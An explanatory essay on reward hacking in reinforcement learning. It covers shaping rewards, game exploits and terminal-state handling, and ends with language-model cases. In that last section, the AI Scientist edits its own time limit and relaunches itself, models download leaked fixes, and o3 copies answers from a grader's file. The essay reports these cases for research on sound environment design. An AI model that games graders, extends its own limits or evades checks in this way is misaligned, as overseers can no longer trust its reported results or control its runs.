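In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. An episode ended when the bicycle fell over or reached the goal. Because an untrained agent almost never reaches a distant goal by chance, they added a reward for riding towards it. In their first experiments, they did not penalize riding away, and the agent rode in circles near the starting point.

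Suppose the reward is 1 for every metre the bicycle gets closer to the goal and 0 for every metre it moves away. On a circle with a radius of 30 metres and a distant goal, each lap brings the bicycle 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres back, so the agent earns 60 per lap. A straight ride to a goal 1,000 metres away earns 1,000 and ends the episode. Without discounting, circling earns more than the straight ride after 17 laps.

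This can't be the whole explanation. The straight route earns 1 per metre ridden, compared with about 0.32 on the circle, so an agent that discounts later rewards heavily should still head for the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm point out that circles of a certain radius are also stable for a bicycle. A learner that still falls often on a straight course could settle on circling because it gives some reward with a low risk of falling.

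### Rewards that cancel around a loop

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, uses the bicycle as an example and introduces potential-based shaping. This method adds a reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) at each step, where Φ is a potential that the designer chooses to represent how promising each state is.

For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Without discounting, a metre towards the goal then earns +1 and a metre away from it earns −1. Around any loop of states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁ and back to s₀, the rewards are

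[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s₀) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = 0

Over a full lap, every potential is added once and subtracted once, so the agent loses in the second half the 60 points it gained in the first.

With discounting, a lap of n steps adds up to (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀), which is generally not zero. Circling still gains nothing over the alternatives, because the discounted shaping rewards over T steps add up to

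γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

As T grows, the first term vanishes if the potentials are bounded. An endless ride therefore earns −Φ(s₀) in extra reward, whatever route it takes. From a given starting state, the shaping changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also prove that every shaping reward without this form changes the best policy in at least one task, so only this form is safe for a designer who doesn't know the task's dynamics and reward.

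When an episode ends, the term γ^T Φ(s_T) remains unless the potential of the terminal state is zero. Suppose a designer sets Φ to 1,000 minus the distance to the goal in metres, so that all potentials are positive. The table gives the shaping return at γ = 0.99 for a bicycle that is 500 metres from the goal.

| What the agent does | Terminal potential left at 500 | Terminal potential set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
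| Stays 500 metres away forever | −500 | −500 |
| Falls over on the next step | −5 | −500 |

Staying at the same distance gives a shaping reward of (0.99 − 1) × 500 = −5 per step. If the terminal potential is left at 500, a fall incurs the −5 penalty once and prevents any further penalties, so the agent has a reason to fall. If Φ is minus the distance, the shaping reward at 500 metres is +5 per step, and it acts as a survival bonus when the terminal potential is left uncorrected.

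The done flag causes this difference. In an absorbing state with a potential of 500, the formula would add a penalty of −5 at every step forever, for a discounted total of −500. The flag removes those penalties by setting the future value to zero, and a terminal potential of zero restores their total in the last step. At a truncation, the learner should keep the true potential of the last state, because it also keeps that state's estimated value.

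With Φ equal to minus the distance to the goal, the correction gives the agent +500 for falling 500 metres from the goal. This reward only replaces the +5 per step that the agent would have received for staying upright there, although it can look wrong to a designer. Any penalty for falling has to come from the task reward.

### Targets that come back

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in machine learning, 16 of them newly reported by the researchers involved. One of the older accounts comes from a 2016 OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who trained an agent on the score of CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the course, but they had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race.

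The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% more than human players on average. It could not have scored as much by finishing the course normally.

Potential-based shaping would not fix CoastRunners, because it leaves the best policy unchanged, and that policy may well be to circle the lagoon. The designer would have to change the score itself, for example by rewarding each target only once or by replacing the targets with a reward for progress along the course. A time penalty would help only if it exceeded the average reward per step that the agent earns by circling. If a lap takes 20 steps and earns 3 points, the penalty has to be more than 0.15 per step.

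Agents in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit, showed the same pattern as the bicycle. The designers rewarded them for damaging enemy units' health or shields, but one army's shields recover over time. The agents learned to leave these enemies alive, wait for their shields to recover and damage them again.

The agent earned reward when shields fell but lost none when they recovered, just as the bicycle agent earned reward for approaching the goal but lost none for moving away. Subtracting a point for every point of shield that grows back would make the rewards over each cycle add up to zero. Dharna and colleagues report that the designers patched the exploit but don't say how.

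Removing the incentive to go in circles doesn't guarantee that an agent trained with a standard algorithm will stop. In some of Metoyer's key-and-door experiments, PPO agents repeatedly dropped the key and picked it up again, because each pick-up relieved one of their artificial needs. The other two needs stayed high, so these agents averaged a discounted return of −0.94 over 200 layouts of the puzzle. On every layout, some route that solved the puzzle would have given a higher return.

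### Endings in the wrong place

Agents in the StarCraft battles found another exploit at the edge of the map. In early experiments without the damage reward, they learned to run out of the area in which the software let them control their units. The game's built-in computer player then took over and fought well. The episode continued after the agents' part in the battle had ended, so they received the reward for the built-in player's fighting. Their results improved steadily, and the researchers thought that the agents were learning to fight. The designers changed how the software handled the boundary so that the built-in player no longer took over.

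Removing a rule that ends episodes can also expose behaviour the rule had prevented. Simulated walking tasks usually stop when the robot's torso drops below a set height. Batra and colleagues removed this rule for a humanoid robot while searching for as many different gaits as possible. They classified gaits by the share of time each foot touched the ground, and had thought a share near zero was impossible. But the robot fell over immediately and slid forward on its hips, with its torso and hands in the air and its feet hardly touching the ground.

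This result was useful to researchers who wanted variety. It also shows that the height rule had been enforcing part of the task of walking. A fixed horizon prevents the done flag from leaking information, but it also stops the height rule from doing this, so the robot can slide instead of walking unless the reward distinguishes the two.

An agent can also end a task too early by satisfying a faulty test of success. Klissarov and colleagues trained agents on NetHack, a dungeon game, to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. The agents succeeded in an unprecedented 40% of attempts, but without leaving the first level. They killed and ate a yellow mold, which made the player hallucinate and see each monster as a randomly changing character. When a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success. Checking the monster's real identity would prevent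 this.

The table sorts the cases by where the rules departed from what the designer wanted.

| Case | What earned reward | What ended the episode | Fault |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetris | Rising numbers in memory | A full stack, unless the game was paused | End rule |
| StarCraft boundary | Winning the battle | The end of the battle, even if the agents had left | End rule |
| Sliding humanoid | New gaits | A fixed number of steps, even after a fall | End rule |
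| Bicycle | Getting closer to the goal | A fall or arrival | Reward |
| CoastRunners | Hitting targets | The end of the race | Reward |
| StarCraft shields | Damaging enemies | The end of the battle | Reward |
| Road Runner | Points, including repeated ones | Probably the end of the game, not each death | Both |
| NetHack's Oracle | Apparently reaching the Oracle | The same faulty test | Both |

CoastRunners is under "Reward" because a time limit on the race would leave the lagoon as attractive as before. Other placements are more debatable. Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classified the StarCraft boundary exploit as a reward fault if the designers had fixed it with a penalty. Looping in imitation learning, where agents put off reaching the goal, would also belong under "Both", since it happens only when the reward is positive and ending the episode gives no reward.

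### When the environment gives a language model the answer

Language models that write and run code can sometimes change the rule that ends a run. The AI Scientist, a system that runs machine learning experiments and writes them up, had a two-hour limit for each run. When one experiment took too long, the system edited its code to extend the limit to four hours instead of making the experiment faster. In another run, it added a command that restarted its own script, which then kept launching itself until it crashed. Putting the time limit where the system cannot edit it would prevent the system from extending it.

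In reinforcement learning for language models, an episode is usually one attempt at a task. The model writes text, uses tools, reads the results and then receives a grade. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way in 147 environments, with up to nine copies working together. Their method gives every piece of text in an attempt the same credit, based on the total reward. It doesn't need a value estimate for the next state, so there is no such estimate for a done flag to set to zero. Information about the right answer can still reach the model through what it reads.

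The team found that 60 of the environments returned some form of the reference answer to the model, whether in feedback, error messages or extra data attached to tool results. In one collection of programming tasks, each failed submission came back with the names of all the hidden tests and whether the code had passed them. The team changed the environments to report only correctness, scores and counts.

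Even a bare "incorrect" is useful to a model that can submit again. If a question has four possible answers, the model can be certain of success by the fourth attempt. The team added a per-session lock against repeat grading, and 48 environments adopted it, though this doesn't show how many the model had exploited. In 24 environments, the opposite problem occurred, and the episode ended when the software couldn't grade an input. The fix was to let the attempt continue.

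If a correct answer ends the episode and an incorrect one doesn't, a model that gets another turn can infer that its answer was wrong, even without any feedback text. Zarov and colleagues have no separate category for this, so their audit doesn't show how common it was. Making the first grade final would make this information useless within that attempt, because a later answer couldn't change the result.

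The team corrected the reward design of 11 environments, and some of the faults resembled those in games. The problems included rewards that grew with the number of tool calls and passive play that scored as well as active play. A reward per tool call is close to a survival bonus, since a model can collect more by prolonging the task. The fixes included giving rewards only at the end and comparing scores with a passive player's.

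An agent can also benefit from quitting. The team considered making the grader raise an error whenever its protective sandbox failed, but rejected the idea because an agent could deliberately disable the sandbox to abort the session. If the training software discards aborted sessions, an agent that expects a bad grade can avoid it by causing a crash. But recording every crash as a zero penalizes the model for faults in the software.

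When the team removed one source of leaked solutions, the model often found another. In one set of programming tasks, the team removed later versions of the code, but in 24 of 66 audited sessions the model downloaded the project or its fix from the internet. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The difference suggests that the average score would have been a misleading measure of programming ability.

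Finished models also use such leaks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models tasks with shortcuts and found exploits in 0% to 13.9% of runs, depending on the model. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to search a large log for certain identifiers, which normally took about eight tool calls. Instead, it found a file intended for the grader and copied the answers in two calls. Making the environments harder to exploit, for example by removing access to such files, cut the exploit rate by 5.7 percentage points (a relative reduction of 88%) without lowering the success rate.
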